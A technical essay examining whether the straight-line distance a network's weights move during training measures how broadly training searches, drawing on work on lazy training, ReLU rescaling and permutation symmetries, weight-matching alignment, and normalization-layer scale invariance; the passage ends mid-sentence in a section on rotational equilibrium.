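# Does Euclidean distance in weight space measure how widely training searches?

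## What it would mean for training to search widely

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights, the initialization, and changes them step by step until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the outputs its designers want. In gradient descent, the usual method, a computer works out at each step how a slight increase in each weight would change the error (the loss), then nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers it. Stochastic gradient descent, the version in common use, estimates these effects from a small random batch of examples. Engineers can also fine-tune an already trained network by training it further on something new, in which case the initialization is the pretrained weights.

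Weight space has one dimension for each weight, so a full setting of the weights is a point in that space, and training traces a path through it. The displacement is the straight-line distance between the two ends of the path, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each weight.

Consider a model with two weights that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose initial weights are drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1. Suppose they start at (0.2, 0.1), and the only training example has input (3, 4) and target output 3.5. The untrained model outputs 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 1, which is 2.5 too low. If the loss is half the squared error, each step of gradient descent changes the weights by the shortfall times the input times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.02, the first step adds (0.15, 0.2), and the output rises to 2.25. Every further step halves the remaining error,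 and the weights converge to (0.5, 0.5). Their displacement from initialization is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Gradient descent moved in a straight line to the nearest solution and never computed the loss at other solutions that fit the example equally well, such as (−0.1, 0.95).

### From a short distance to a local search

Large networks often finish training close to where they began, and some people conclude from this that training is a local search. Written out in full, the reasoning has three premises:

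1. Training moved the weights only a small distance from the initialization.
2. A process that stays in a small region of weight space explores few alternatives.
3. A process that explores few alternatives steers one model and does not select among many.

The conclusion is that training steers one model locally. Writers rarely state the whole argument at once. More often, they argue for one step and assume the others.

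Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function*, gave experimental evidence that training moves the weights only a small distance. They trained networks with two hidden layers, each 10 to 1,000 units wide, on three collections of small images (digits, clothing and handwritten symbols), typically for 1,000 passes through the data. To make the movement visible, they stamped a letter "a" onto the weights between the hidden layers by setting every weight outside the letter's shape to zero before training. In a network 512 units wide, the letter was still legible after 1,000 passes, and stamped networks reached about the same loss as unstamped ones. On the symbols, networks narrower than about 300 units did worse. The smallest moved far from their initial weights and learned poorly, while midsize ones improved for a while and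 then diverged, with the loss and the distance jumping together. The researchers never saw a network reach a good solution far from its initial weights, and hypothesized that training has "no ability to effectively explore more than a relatively small region" around them.

The experiments support the first premise for small image classifiers of this kind, but they support the hypothesis less strongly. The networks that travelled farthest were the ones that failed, so if distance measured the breadth of the search, the failed networks would have searched most widely. Jesus and colleagues also suggest that the distances may be short without any limit on exploration, because a network with far more weights than it needs probably has a good solution close to any random start. In that case, a small displacement reflects how densely solutions fill weight space and does not show how far gradient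 descent could travel if the nearest solution were distant.

They measure distance as the root-mean-square change per weight, which is the displacement divided by the square root of the number of weights, and treat it as the "work" that the optimizer performs. Wider networks need a smaller change per weight to reach a given loss, but they also have more weights, so the same change per weight is a larger displacement. On the digit images, a network 100 units wide has about 89,000 weights and one 1,000 units wide has about 1.8 million, so a change of 0.01 per weight is a displacement of about 3 in the narrow network and 13 in the wide one.

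John Wentworth's forum post *Updating the lottery ticket hypothesis* (2021) explicitly connects distance in weight space to search. Wentworth argues that the weights of a large network change so little in training that a linear approximation around the initialization describes the network well throughout. The models "searched over" are then roughly the functions that this approximation can express. Although this search is local in weight space, Wentworth expects the linear neighbourhood to contain many exact fits to the training data, and he describes stochastic gradient descent as picking one of them, in effect at random.

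In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Wentworth's title refers to. It holds that a randomly initialized network contains small subnetworks, called "winning tickets", that can train in isolation to about the accuracy of the whole network. The forum post *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* takes this to mean that much of what matters in training happens at initialization rather than during optimization. A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that the original experiments show less than this, because a subnetwork that could succeed alone need not be one that ordinary training finds and uses.

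Research on language models now also draws inferences between changes in weights and changes in behaviour, in both directions. In the experiments in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own outputs, brought large gains while updating only 5–30% of the weights. This counts against the assumption, which the paper says researchers often make, that new behaviour requires substantial changes to the weights. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the fact that most weights stay unchanged to explain why this kind of training tends to preserve what the pretrained model could already do. Neither finding establishes how far the model moved in weight space, since a few weights can change by a large amount.

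### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, describes the contrast between selecting and steering by splitting optimization processes into two clusters. A selection process constructs a candidate, gets feedback on its quality and tries again. It can construct any element of the search space, the quality of a candidate does not depend on earlier ones, and only the final output counts. A control process gets a single path. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which flies once and uses its sensors to adjust its course, and each adjustment changes which places it can still reach.

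The two call for different measurements. Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed measuring optimization by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. Demski argues that this is fairly objective for a selection process, because the space is explicit and one can compare the output with a randomly chosen element. The missile's alternatives are counterfactual, so somebody has to decide what else it might have done, and different decisions give different answers.

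Gradient descent is hard to classify as either selection or control. A computer can load any weight setting and score it, the score does not depend on how training reached that setting, and it does not matter how bad the intermediate networks were. Demski therefore puts stochastic gradient descent "solidly" on the selection side. Yet it holds only one network at a time, and each step limits what it can try next. Demski's answer is that a local search is a selection process that contains a controller, which chooses the next point to evaluate. If that is right, the third premise sets up a false choice, because training could steer one model locally and still be a selection process.

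People disagree about whether gradient descent selects among candidates, and about how much its path limits the models it can reach. Raymond Douglas's forum post *Optimisation* lists gradient descent on Atari games as a "selective" process, alongside bacteria that develop antibiotic resistance. A commenter there objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection, and no competition. Another replied that it can be seen as selecting among all the possible local steps, with the slope of the loss as the criterion. Under a different post, *Models don't get reward*, a commenter warned against thinking only about which models would score well, because there is no path to a model with very high reward if the models near it in weight space earn little. A further comment in that discussion makes the opposite case for ordinary supervised training, on the grounds that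 a space of so many dimensions always has some direction out of a poor region. Its writer expected reinforcement learning to depend more on its path, because each update changes the data the model will produce and train on next.

Demski also suggests that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. A chess program is a controller if we ask whether it wins the game, and a selector if we look at how it compares moves. Gradient descent would then be either, depending on the question.

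### Four meanings of a wide search

"Widely" could refer to how much the network's function changed, whether its internal features changed, how many candidates training evaluated, or how improbable the result was at the start. Displacement could be used to measure any of these. If the weights end exactly where they began, the network has its old function and features, and is no more unusual than any other random draw, though training may still have tried many settings along the way. These inferences become unreliable when the displacement is small but not zero.

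How much training changes a model's function depends on which inputs are compared, and a single distance between weights cannot reflect that. In the two-weight model, training raised the output on the input (3, 4) from 1 to 3.5 but left the output on (4, −3) at 0.5. Small edits to the weights can also have large effects. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Reasoning and Adaptation*, setting fewer than 0.05% of a language model's weights to zero, with no other change, matched full fine-tuning in the largest models. If the deleted weights were of typical size, the length of that edit is only about 2% of the length of the whole list of weights.

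The second premise is also doubtful here, because a small region of weight space may contain many different functions. Gan and Isola found in *Neural Thickets* that models specialized for diverse tasks fill a substantial fraction of the neighbourhood around a large, well-pretrained model's weights. Such specialists are very rare around small or poorly trained models, and finding them requires a structured method like gradient descent. Training that moves the same short distance in two networks can therefore pass up many alternatives in one and almost none in the other.

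Some practical questions depend on how much the model's function changes. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) found that how much a fine-tuned model forgets depends on how far its output probabilities on the new task have shifted from the original model's. The paper measured this shift by KL divergence, which expresses in nats or bits how far one probability distribution departs from another.

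Features are the quantities that a network computes between its input and its output, such as whether an image has an edge at a certain spot. In lazy training, the network behaves throughout like its linear approximation at the starting weights. Its features barely change from initialization, and training only learns how to combine them. In feature learning, also called the rich regime, the features change substantially. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019) named lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave a formal criterion for it, and traced it to a choice of scale. Almost any model whose output starts near zero will train lazily if that output is multiplied by a large enough constant. Scaling the output down pushes the same network toward feature learning, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) explains. Networks can fall anywhere between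 these extremes, and the literature reviewed in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) ties a network's position to the size of its initial weights, both overall and from layer to layer. In practice, networks often operate far from the lazy limit, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026).

Many researchers use displacement to distinguish lazy training from feature learning. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), for example, describes the lazy regime as the one where the weights remain close to their initialization, and feature learning as the one where they change significantly. An experiment by Chizat and colleagues fits this usage. They trained a two-layer network on data generated by a smaller network with three neurons. When the initial weights were small, the trained neurons turned to match the three that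 generated the data. The neurons never matched those three when the initial weights were large, and the weights moved only slightly. The training loss came close to zero both times. But displacement and feature learning may not always go together. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that features, suitably defined, still evolve in very wide networks whose individual weights hardly leave their initial values. And the two-weight model moved by 0.5 even though it has no internal features to change.

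The number of candidates depends largely on how they are counted. Jesus and colleagues trained in batches of 128 on a digit collection with 60,000 training images, so a run of 1,000 passes visits about 469,000 weight settings. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps would roughly double that count but leave the endpoint almost where it was. It is also unclear what should count as a candidate. A gradient gives the slope of the loss in every direction, so each step provides a rough estimate of the loss at every nearby setting, including those that gradient descent never visits.

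That leaves improbability, which is closest to Yudkowsky's idea of a small target and which researchers can express in bits of selection. A solution can be close to a random starting point and still be improbable. In the two-weight model, drawing both weights at random between −1 and 1 gives an output within 0.1 of the required 3.5 about once in 69 draws, and within 0.001 only about once in 6,900. The stricter target is about a hundred times harder to hit by chance, but the displacement gradient descent needs to reach it grows only from 0.48 to 0.50.

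## Rescaling and permuting units without changing the function

In the two-weight model, every change to the weights changes the function. Larger networks have families of weight settings that compute exactly the same output for every input, even when the settings are very far apart. A symmetry is a change to the weights that moves a network from one setting in a family to another. Symmetries can make identical functions look distant, and one kind can also make different functions look close.

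### Rescaling a ReLU unit

A typical network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed activation function, and multiplies the output by its outgoing weights to pass it on. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A ReLU unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a contributes a · max(0, w·x) on input x.

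For any positive number α, max(0, αz) = α max(0, z). Multiplying the incoming weights by α thus multiplies the unit's output by α, and dividing the outgoing weight by α cancels the effect:

(a/α) · max(0, αw·x) = a · max(0, w·x).

If the unit also adds a constant (a bias) to its weighted sum, the bias needs the same factor as the incoming weights.

A unit with incoming weights (3, 4) and outgoing weight 2 contributes 2 × 7 = 14 on the input (1, 1). Rescaling by 10 changes the incoming weights to (30, 40) and the outgoing weight to 0.2, so the unit still contributes 0.2 × 70 = 14. The contribution is also unchanged on every other input. But the unit has moved in weight space by √(27² + 36² + 1.8²), or about 45, which is more than eight times the length of its original weight vector. Rescaling by 1,000 would move it by nearly 5,000.

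Rescaling can also shrink the distance between units that compute different functions. A unit with incoming weights (4, 3) and outgoing weight 2 computes something different from the first unit and lies 1.4 away from it. Dividing both units' incoming weights by 1,000 and multiplying their outgoing weights by 1,000 reduces the distance to 0.0014 without changing what either unit computes.

### Flat and sharp copies of one network

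In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this freedom to challenge a popular explanation of why trained networks do well on new data. According to that explanation, training tends to find flat minima, where the loss stays low over a wide region of weight space, and flat minima generalize better than sharp ones. Dinh and colleagues worked out how rescaling affects three measures of flatness in ReLU networks.

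One measure is the volume of the connected region in which the loss stays about the same. Rescaling by α stretches such a region by α along each incoming weight and shrinks it by α along each outgoing weight. The example unit has two incoming weights and one outgoing weight, so rescaling by 10 makes the region ten times larger. With equal numbers of incoming and outgoing weights the volume stays the same, but repeated rescaling produces an endless series of separate regions of that size, all joined by settings with about the same loss. Either way the total volume is infinite, and every minimum counts as equally flat. (Weighting the volume by the probability of drawing each setting at initialization, as measures of local volume do, keeps it finite.)

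Another measure is curvature, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes. Rescaling by 10 multiplies the curvature along the outgoing weight by 100 and divides the curvature along the incoming weights by 100. Any minimum with some curvature therefore has equivalent copies that are arbitrarily sharp.

The remaining measure is the highest loss within a fixed radius of the minimum. Rescaling the example unit by 0.002 gives incoming weights (0.006, 0.008) and outgoing weight 1,000. The incoming weights now have length 0.01, so a move of that size can set them to zero and switch the unit off. If a whole layer is rescaled this way, a network with constant output lies very close to the rescaled one. Displacement has the same problem, since a move of 0.01 can erase what one rescaled copy of the unit computes and a move of 45 can leave the function unchanged.

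Dinh and colleagues conclude that the geometry of weight space cannot be tied to a function's behaviour without specifying how the weights encode the function. Their proofs establish that sharp copies exist, but not that training ever reaches one. The proofs also do not invalidate the experiments in which flatter minima generalized better. Dinh and colleagues could not find a rescaling that defeats sharpness measured within a randomly chosen subspace.

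Later papers report the same problem. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that rescaling individual neurons can still change measures of flatness, and calls the general problem unsolved. Pal and Rai found it in a standard method for estimating how uncertain a network's predictions are (*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, 2026). The method depends on curvature and on the length of the weights, so it assigns different uncertainties to rescaled copies of one network.

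Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, states that a number meant to describe a model's function must be the same for all weight settings that compute that function. Karasan changed the internal coordinates of five language models and adjusted the neighbouring weights so that each model still computed the same function. A procedure for judging whether a retrieved text contains the evidence for an answer then gave a different verdict in a median of 26% of cases. Rerunning the procedure with new random seeds on the unaltered models changed none of 1,200 verdicts. Displacement fails Karasan's requirement in any network with rescaling symmetry.

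### Reordering the units of a layer

Swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged because the next layer sums their contributions, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. In matrix form, a permutation matrix P turns the incoming weights W₁ into PW₁, the biases b₁ into Pb₁ and the outgoing weights W₂ into W₂Pᵀ. The activation function acts on each unit separately, so reordering the units before or after it gives the same result, and the permutation cancels because PᵀP = I. This holds for any activation function, not only ReLU, as long as every unit uses the same one.

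A layer of n units has n! orderings, which for 512 units is about 10^1,166. Each layer's units can be reordered independently, so the counts multiply. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives about 10^3,498 equivalent copies for a network with three such layers, and 10^55,109 for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. The paper's upper estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10^82.

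Reordering cannot move a network arbitrarily far, because it keeps every weight and changes only its position in the list. The norm of the list, ‖θ‖, stays the same. If πθ is the reordered list, then

‖θ − πθ‖² = ‖θ‖² + ‖πθ‖² − 2 θ·πθ = 2‖θ‖² − 2 θ·πθ.

The dot product θ·πθ multiplies each unit's weights by those of the unit that took its place. A random reordering leaves only one unit where it was, on average, so nearly all of these products are between different units. If the units are independent and their weights average zero, the positive and negative products nearly cancel in a large layer, and the distance between θ and πθ is about √2 times the norm of θ. For example, suppose one unit has weights (3, 4, 2) and another has weights (2, −2, 1), with the outgoing weight listed last. Their dot product is zero, and the norm of the pair is √38, or about 6.2. Swapping them moves the network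 by √76, or about 8.7, which is exactly √2 times the norm. Units with similar weights would move less.

By the same calculation, two unrelated networks with equal norms and independent, zero-mean weights also lie about √2 times their norm apart. Two trained networks this far apart could therefore compute the same function or be unrelated.

*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why separate training runs end at different copies. The usual random initializations make every ordering of the units equally likely. Gradient-based training preserves the initial ordering, so if we reorder the initial weights and train on the same data, we get the same final weights in the new order. The random initialization therefore determines which copy a run reaches.

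*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists other symmetries besides rescaling and reordering, including some in attention, the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different parts of a text. Attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, so multiplying one by any invertible matrix leaves the scores unchanged if the other is adjusted to compensate. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) also considers adding units that cancel one another out and splitting one unit's contribution among several duplicates. With these changes, networks that compute exactly the same function can have nearly uncorrelated internal representations.

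### Aligning networks before comparing them

One fix is to undo the reordering before measuring the distance. Ainsworth and colleagues offer three ways to do so. Activation matching runs both networks on the same data and pairs up units that respond alike. Weight matching needs no data and tries to reorder one network's units to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's. Finding the best reordering is intractable in general for networks with more than two layers of weights, because the best order for one layer depends on the order of its neighbours. The method therefore solves for one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. This usually takes seconds to minutes. The third method searches for a reordering that gives the average of the two networks a low loss, which works slightly better but takes far more computation.

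The test was whether the two networks were linearly connected, meaning that performance stays good all along the straight line between their weights. The loss barrier is the most by which the loss on that line exceeds the average loss of its two ends. Before alignment, performance fell substantially between separately trained networks. Alignment removed the barrier for digit classifiers and for very wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. On the much larger ImageNet collection, it lowered the barrier by 67%. A barrier remained for networks of standard width on CIFAR-10 and for networks early in training.

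Ainsworth and colleagues argue from this that the loss landscape often has nearly a single basin once one allows for reordering the units. They also constructed solutions that no reordering can connect, so the single basin must depend partly on how gradient descent chooses solutions. Much of the distance between runs may come from the order of the units, so runs that end far apart don't prove that training can reach many different solutions.

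Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, measured how alignment changes the distance. They averaged results over five trials and measured the barrier at the midpoint of the line. A negative barrier means the loss at the midpoint was lower than the average loss at the two ends.

| Training images and network | Distance before alignment | Distance after | Reduction | Barrier after |
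|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 799.5 | 746.5 | 6.6% | 0.035 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 710.8 | 661.1 | 7.0% | 0.167 |
| Clothing, fully connected | 121.9 | 100.0 | 17.9% | −0.183 |
| Digits, fully connected | 81.2 | 64.8 | 20.3% | −0.033 |

After alignment, the barriers are small or absent, but about 80% to 93% of the distance remains. If the two VGG11 networks had equal norms and were at right angles before alignment, they would still be at about 83 degrees after it. The aligned networks are too far apart for closeness to explain the small or absent barriers. Estimating the VGG11 barrier from the slope and curvature of the loss at the two ends gave about 3, some 80 times the measured value.

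Ito and colleagues explain the result by the fact that each layer's weight matrix stretches some input directions strongly and others weakly. They argue that alignment mainly matches the strongly stretched directions, which do most to determine the layer's output. The distance that remains after alignment would then come largely from differences that hardly affect the function.

Reordering alone often leaves a barrier between transformers. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, 2025) therefore also rotate the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its output. They match attention heads by comparing products of matrices, such as the query-key product, because networks can split the same product into different factors. With these additions, they found lines with low or no barriers between separately trained vision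 transformers and between separately trained GPT-2 language models.

Some studies now routinely align networks before comparing their weights. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026), for example, aligned hidden layers of up to 1,024 units across random seeds. But alignment can fail. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) found that weight matching did not align networks during roughly their first 80 passes through the data. It also failed on pruned networks for which the researchers already knew a good reordering. A large distance after alignment may therefore reflect a poor match.

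### Distances that ignore symmetries

A more general repair is to treat all equivalent weight settings as a single point, which gives what mathematicians call a quotient space. An obvious candidate for distance in this space is the shortest distance between any copy of one network and any copy of the other. This works for reordering, which preserves lengths, but fails for rescaling. The units with incoming weights (3, 4) and (4, 3) compute different functions, yet they have copies arbitrarily close together, so the distance between them is zero.

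One way to avoid this problem is to choose a standard copy of each network. Pal and Rai do this by fixing the ratio between the lengths of each unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors. If the two lengths are set equal, the example unit has incoming weights of about (1.90, 2.53) and an outgoing weight of about 3.16, whichever rescaled copy we start from.

Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, instead measure a small step by how much it changes the network's outputs on a given set of inputs. They split the step into a vertical part, which runs along the symmetries, and a horizontal part. To a first approximation, only the horizontal part changes the function. The method covers networks with one hidden layer and excludes degenerate cases, such as units with zero weights or two units that compute the same feature.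 It is simplest when each unit squares its weighted sum, so that the network outputs Σ aᵢ(wᵢ·x)². The function then depends only on the matrix Q = Σ aᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ, so one can compare two networks through their matrices.

Path-based metrics multiply the weights along each path from an input of the network to an output. The example unit has two paths, with products 3 × 2 = 6 and 4 × 2 = 8. After rescaling by 10, the products are 30 × 0.2 = 6 and 40 × 0.2 = 8, so rescaling doesn't change a distance between lists of path products. Zhao and colleagues describe a 2015 algorithm, Path-SGD, that uses such a distance to limit the size of each training step. *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks* (2019) answers Dinh and colleagues by redefining flatness in terms of path products. Its definition uses a smaller set of basis paths, because some products can be calculated from others.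 For example, a unit with two inputs and two outputs has four paths, but if no weight is zero, any three of the products determine the fourth.

Units with the same path products can also compute different functions. A unit with incoming weights (−3, −4) and outgoing weight −2 has the same products, 6 and 8, as one with incoming weights (3, 4) and outgoing weight 2, but on the input (1, 1) it contributes 0 instead of 14. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) supplements the products with a record of which paths are active on each input, and rescaling changes neither. Reordering the units still reorders the paths, so the units of separate runs also need to be aligned.

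### Whether a single run drifts along its symmetries

The existence of distant copies does not mean that a training run wanders among them. The loss depends on the weights only through the function, so L(αw, a/α) = L(w, a) for every positive α. Differentiating with respect to α at α = 1 gives

w·∇L_w − a ∂L/∂a = 0,

where ∇L_w is the gradient with respect to the incoming weights. The left side is the dot product of the full gradient with (w, −a), which is the direction in which the unit starts to move when we rescale it. The gradient is therefore at right angles to that direction. The same reasoning applies to every continuous symmetry, since the loss is constant along it and the gradient has no component in a direction where the loss is constant.

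Gradient flow is gradient descent idealized to have infinitely small steps. Under it, ‖w‖² − a² changes at the rate −2(w·∇L_w − a ∂L/∂a), which is zero, so the balance between incoming and outgoing weights is conserved. Zhao and colleagues credit this result for ReLU-like networks to Du and others in 2018. They compare it to Noether's theorem, which links symmetries to conservation laws in physics.

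The example unit starts with a balance of 25 − 4 = 21, which stays constant under gradient flow. The copy rescaled by 10 has a balance of 2,499.96, and no two rescaled copies have the same balance, so gradient flow can never take the unit from one copy to another.

Reordering units is not a continuous change, so a run cannot drift along it. A run might still end at one copy of a solution when a reordered copy was closer to its start. In a network with one hidden layer, this cannot happen if each unit moves less than half the distance from its starting weights to those of the nearest other unit, because each trained unit is then closest to its own starting point. Independent units of equal norm start about √2 times that norm apart, so each can move by roughly 70% of its norm and still meet this condition. In the experiment by Jesus and colleagues, the letter stamped on the weights stayed legible,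 which suggests that the units kept their places.

The symmetries therefore distort comparisons between separate runs more than they distort the displacement of a single run. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) studies an intermediate case, in which networks start from the same weights except for a slight perturbation. The networks diverged during training and barriers formed between them, but weight matching did not lower those barriers. For two kinds of transformer, the matching left every unit in place. The matching is only approximate, but this is some evidence that runs with a shared start diverge for reasons other than the order of their units.

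Even under gradient flow, displacement depends on which copy a run starts from. Suppose the only training example is the input (0.6, 0.8), and training has to raise the example unit's output on it from 10 to 20. Starting from incoming weights (3, 4) and outgoing weight 2, the weights move by about 1.7. Starting from the copy with incoming weights (30, 40) and outgoing weight 0.2, they move by only 0.2, almost all of it in the outgoing weight. The two runs have the same initial function and the same final function, but the first displacement is about eight times the second.

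Real training also departs from gradient flow. A step with learning rate η changes the balance by η²(‖∇L_w‖² − (∂L/∂a)²). In the example, with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.01, the first step lowers the balance from 21 to 20.79. This change tends to reduce the imbalance between incoming and outgoing weights, because large incoming weights produce a large gradient on the outgoing weight. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which the imbalance shrank exponentially at large learning rates.

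Noise from random batches adds to this effect. The loss on each batch has the same symmetries as the full loss, so each batch gradient is still at right angles to the directions in which those symmetries move the weights, and noise would cause no drift if the steps were infinitely small. With finite steps, noise prolongs the drift because batch gradients can be nonzero even at a minimum of the full loss, so each further step can shift the balance again. Zhao and colleagues describe a proof that stochastic gradient descent favours balanced solutions when the loss has a rescaling symmetry.

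Adam, an optimizer widely used for language models, divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of that gradient's typical size. Its steps no longer point along the gradient, so even tiny steps can have a component along a symmetry.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight in proportion to its size, breaks the conservation law. If it acts at rate λ alongside gradient flow, the imbalance decays as e^(−2λt). Suppose the training data hold the example unit's function fixed while weight decay evens out the norms of its incoming and outgoing weights. Starting from incoming weights (3, 4) and outgoing weight 2, the unit moves by about 2.2, while the copy that starts at (30, 40) and 0.2 moves by about 47.

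## Normalization layers and weights whose length does not matter

When a ReLU unit's incoming weights grow, its outgoing weight must shrink to keep the function unchanged. Many networks contain normalization layers, which make that compensation unnecessary. Multiplying the weights that feed such a layer by any positive number does not change the function. Such weights are called scale-invariant. Their length does not affect what the network computes, but every change in it counts toward the displacement.

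### What a normalization layer computes

Batch normalization works on one unit at a time. It takes the unit's weighted sums z₁, …, z_B over a batch of B examples, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ:

ẑᵢ = (zᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε).

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Usually the layer then multiplies the result by a learned gain and adds a learned bias.

Suppose a unit has incoming weights (3, 4) and receives a batch of four inputs, (1, 1), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The weighted sums are 7, 6, 4 and 3, with mean 5 and standard deviation 1.58, so the normalized values are 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. With weights (30, 40), the sums, their mean and their standard deviation are all ten times larger, so the normalized values are unchanged, apart from a negligible effect of ε.

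Layer normalization instead computes the mean and standard deviation across all the units of a layer, for a single example. Scaling the weights therefore cancels only if every unit's weights are scaled by the same factor. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023) point out in *Rotational Equilibrium* that this makes the weights scale-invariant only for the layer as a whole, whereas batch normalization makes each unit's weights scale-invariant separately.

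### How scale-invariant weights respond to gradient descent

If L(cw) = L(w) for every positive c, the gradient g is at right angles to w, by the same argument as for ReLU rescaling. By Pythagoras's theorem, every plain gradient step with learning rate η then lengthens the weights:

‖w − ηg‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖².

Without weight decay, the squared length of the weights at the end of training is their initial squared length plus the sum of the squared lengths of all the steps. Under gradient flow, that sum is zero, so the length stays constant.

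Longer weights also have smaller gradients. Moving from cw by cδ has the same effect on the loss as moving from w by δ, so the same change in loss is spread over c times the distance, and

∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c.

A small step rotates the weights by about its own length divided by theirs. If g₁ is the gradient at the point with the same direction and length 1, then ‖g‖ = ‖g₁‖/‖w‖, and

rotation ≈ η‖g‖/‖w‖ = (η/‖w‖²) · ‖g₁‖ radians.

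Since only the direction affects the function, η/‖w‖² is the effective learning rate.

Suppose the gradient at (3, 4) is (−4, 3) and the learning rate is 0.1. The step moves the weights by 0.5, to (3.4, 3.7), which rotates them by 5.7 degrees and lengthens them from 5 to 5.02. At (30, 40) the gradient is (−0.4, 0.3), so the same learning rate moves the weights by 0.05 and rotates them by 0.057 degrees. A learning rate of 10 moves them by 5, to (34, 37), which is ten times (3.4, 3.7), so the rotation is again 5.7 degrees.

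If we multiply the initial weights by c and the learning rate by c², training passes through the same functions in the same order, but the displacement is c times as large.

### Li and Arora's equivalence

Li and Arora (2019), in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning*, used these properties to prove that two very different training recipes produce the same networks. The familiar recipe is stochastic gradient descent with weight decay. Each step multiplies the weights by ρ = 1 − ηλ, where λ is the decay coefficient, and subtracts the gradient of the loss Lₜ on the current batch:

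wₜ₊₁ = ρwₜ − η∇Lₜ(wₜ).

Let vₜ = wₜ/ρ^t, which is the same set of weights with the shrinkage undone. Dividing the equation by ρ^(t+1) gives

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ − ηρ^(−t−1) ∇Lₜ(wₜ).

Because wₜ is ρ^t times vₜ, the gradient at wₜ is ρ^(−t) times the gradient at vₜ. Therefore

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ − ηρ^(−2t−1) ∇Lₜ(vₜ).

One run trains without weight decay, and its learning rate grows by a factor of 1/ρ² at each step. Both runs start from the same weights and use the same batches. Their weights point in the same direction at every step, so the two networks compute the same function.

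With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, ρ is 0.99995. After 100,000 steps, the run without decay has weights about 148 times as long as those of the run with decay, and its learning rate has risen to about 2,200. If the run with decay ends at its starting length, at right angles to its starting direction, its displacement is about 1.4 times the starting length, and the other run's is about 148 times. Yet both runs went through the same functions in the same order, so neither searched more widely.

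The proof also covers momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, though with a different growth factor. Li and Arora tested training with momentum on a 32-layer image classifier. They replaced weight decay with a learning rate that rose by 48% on every pass through the data, and the weights of the layer they tracked grew exponentially. Eighty passes at that rate multiply the learning rate by about 4 × 10^13 and the length of the weights by more than six million. When they converted the full standard schedule in this way, the network performed about as well as it did with the original schedule and weight decay.

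The equivalence is exact only if all the trained weights are scale-invariant, so Li and Arora froze the last layer, which has no normalization after it. They also froze the normalization layers' gains and biases, which could otherwise grow too large for 32-bit numbers.

### Measuring rotation instead of displacement

The angle between the initial weights w₀ and the final weights w_T ignores length:

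θ = arccos(w₀·w_T / (‖w₀‖ ‖w_T‖)).

It is the same for both of Li and Arora's runs. Displacement mixes this rotation with the change in length:

‖w_T − w₀‖² = (‖w_T‖ − ‖w₀‖)² + 2‖w₀‖ ‖w_T‖ (1 − cos θ).

Changing the length of scale-invariant weights does not change the function the network computes. If these weights grow from length 5 to about 12.1 without rotating, they move a distance of about 7.1 and the function stays the same. They move about the same distance if they stay at length 5 and turn through a right angle, but that can change the function.

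Each group of weights that can be rescaled independently needs its own angle. This is one angle per unit under batch normalization and one per layer under layer normalization. A single angle for the whole network would depend on the groups' arbitrary lengths, because the longest groups would dominate it.

### Rotational equilibrium

Gradient steps lengthen scale-invariant weights, and weight decay shortens them in proportion to their length, so the length tends to settle where the two effects balance. If the gradient part of a step has length s, the step changes the squared length from ‖w‖² to (1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + s². The length stays constant when s² is about 2ηλ‖w‖², and the weights then rotate by

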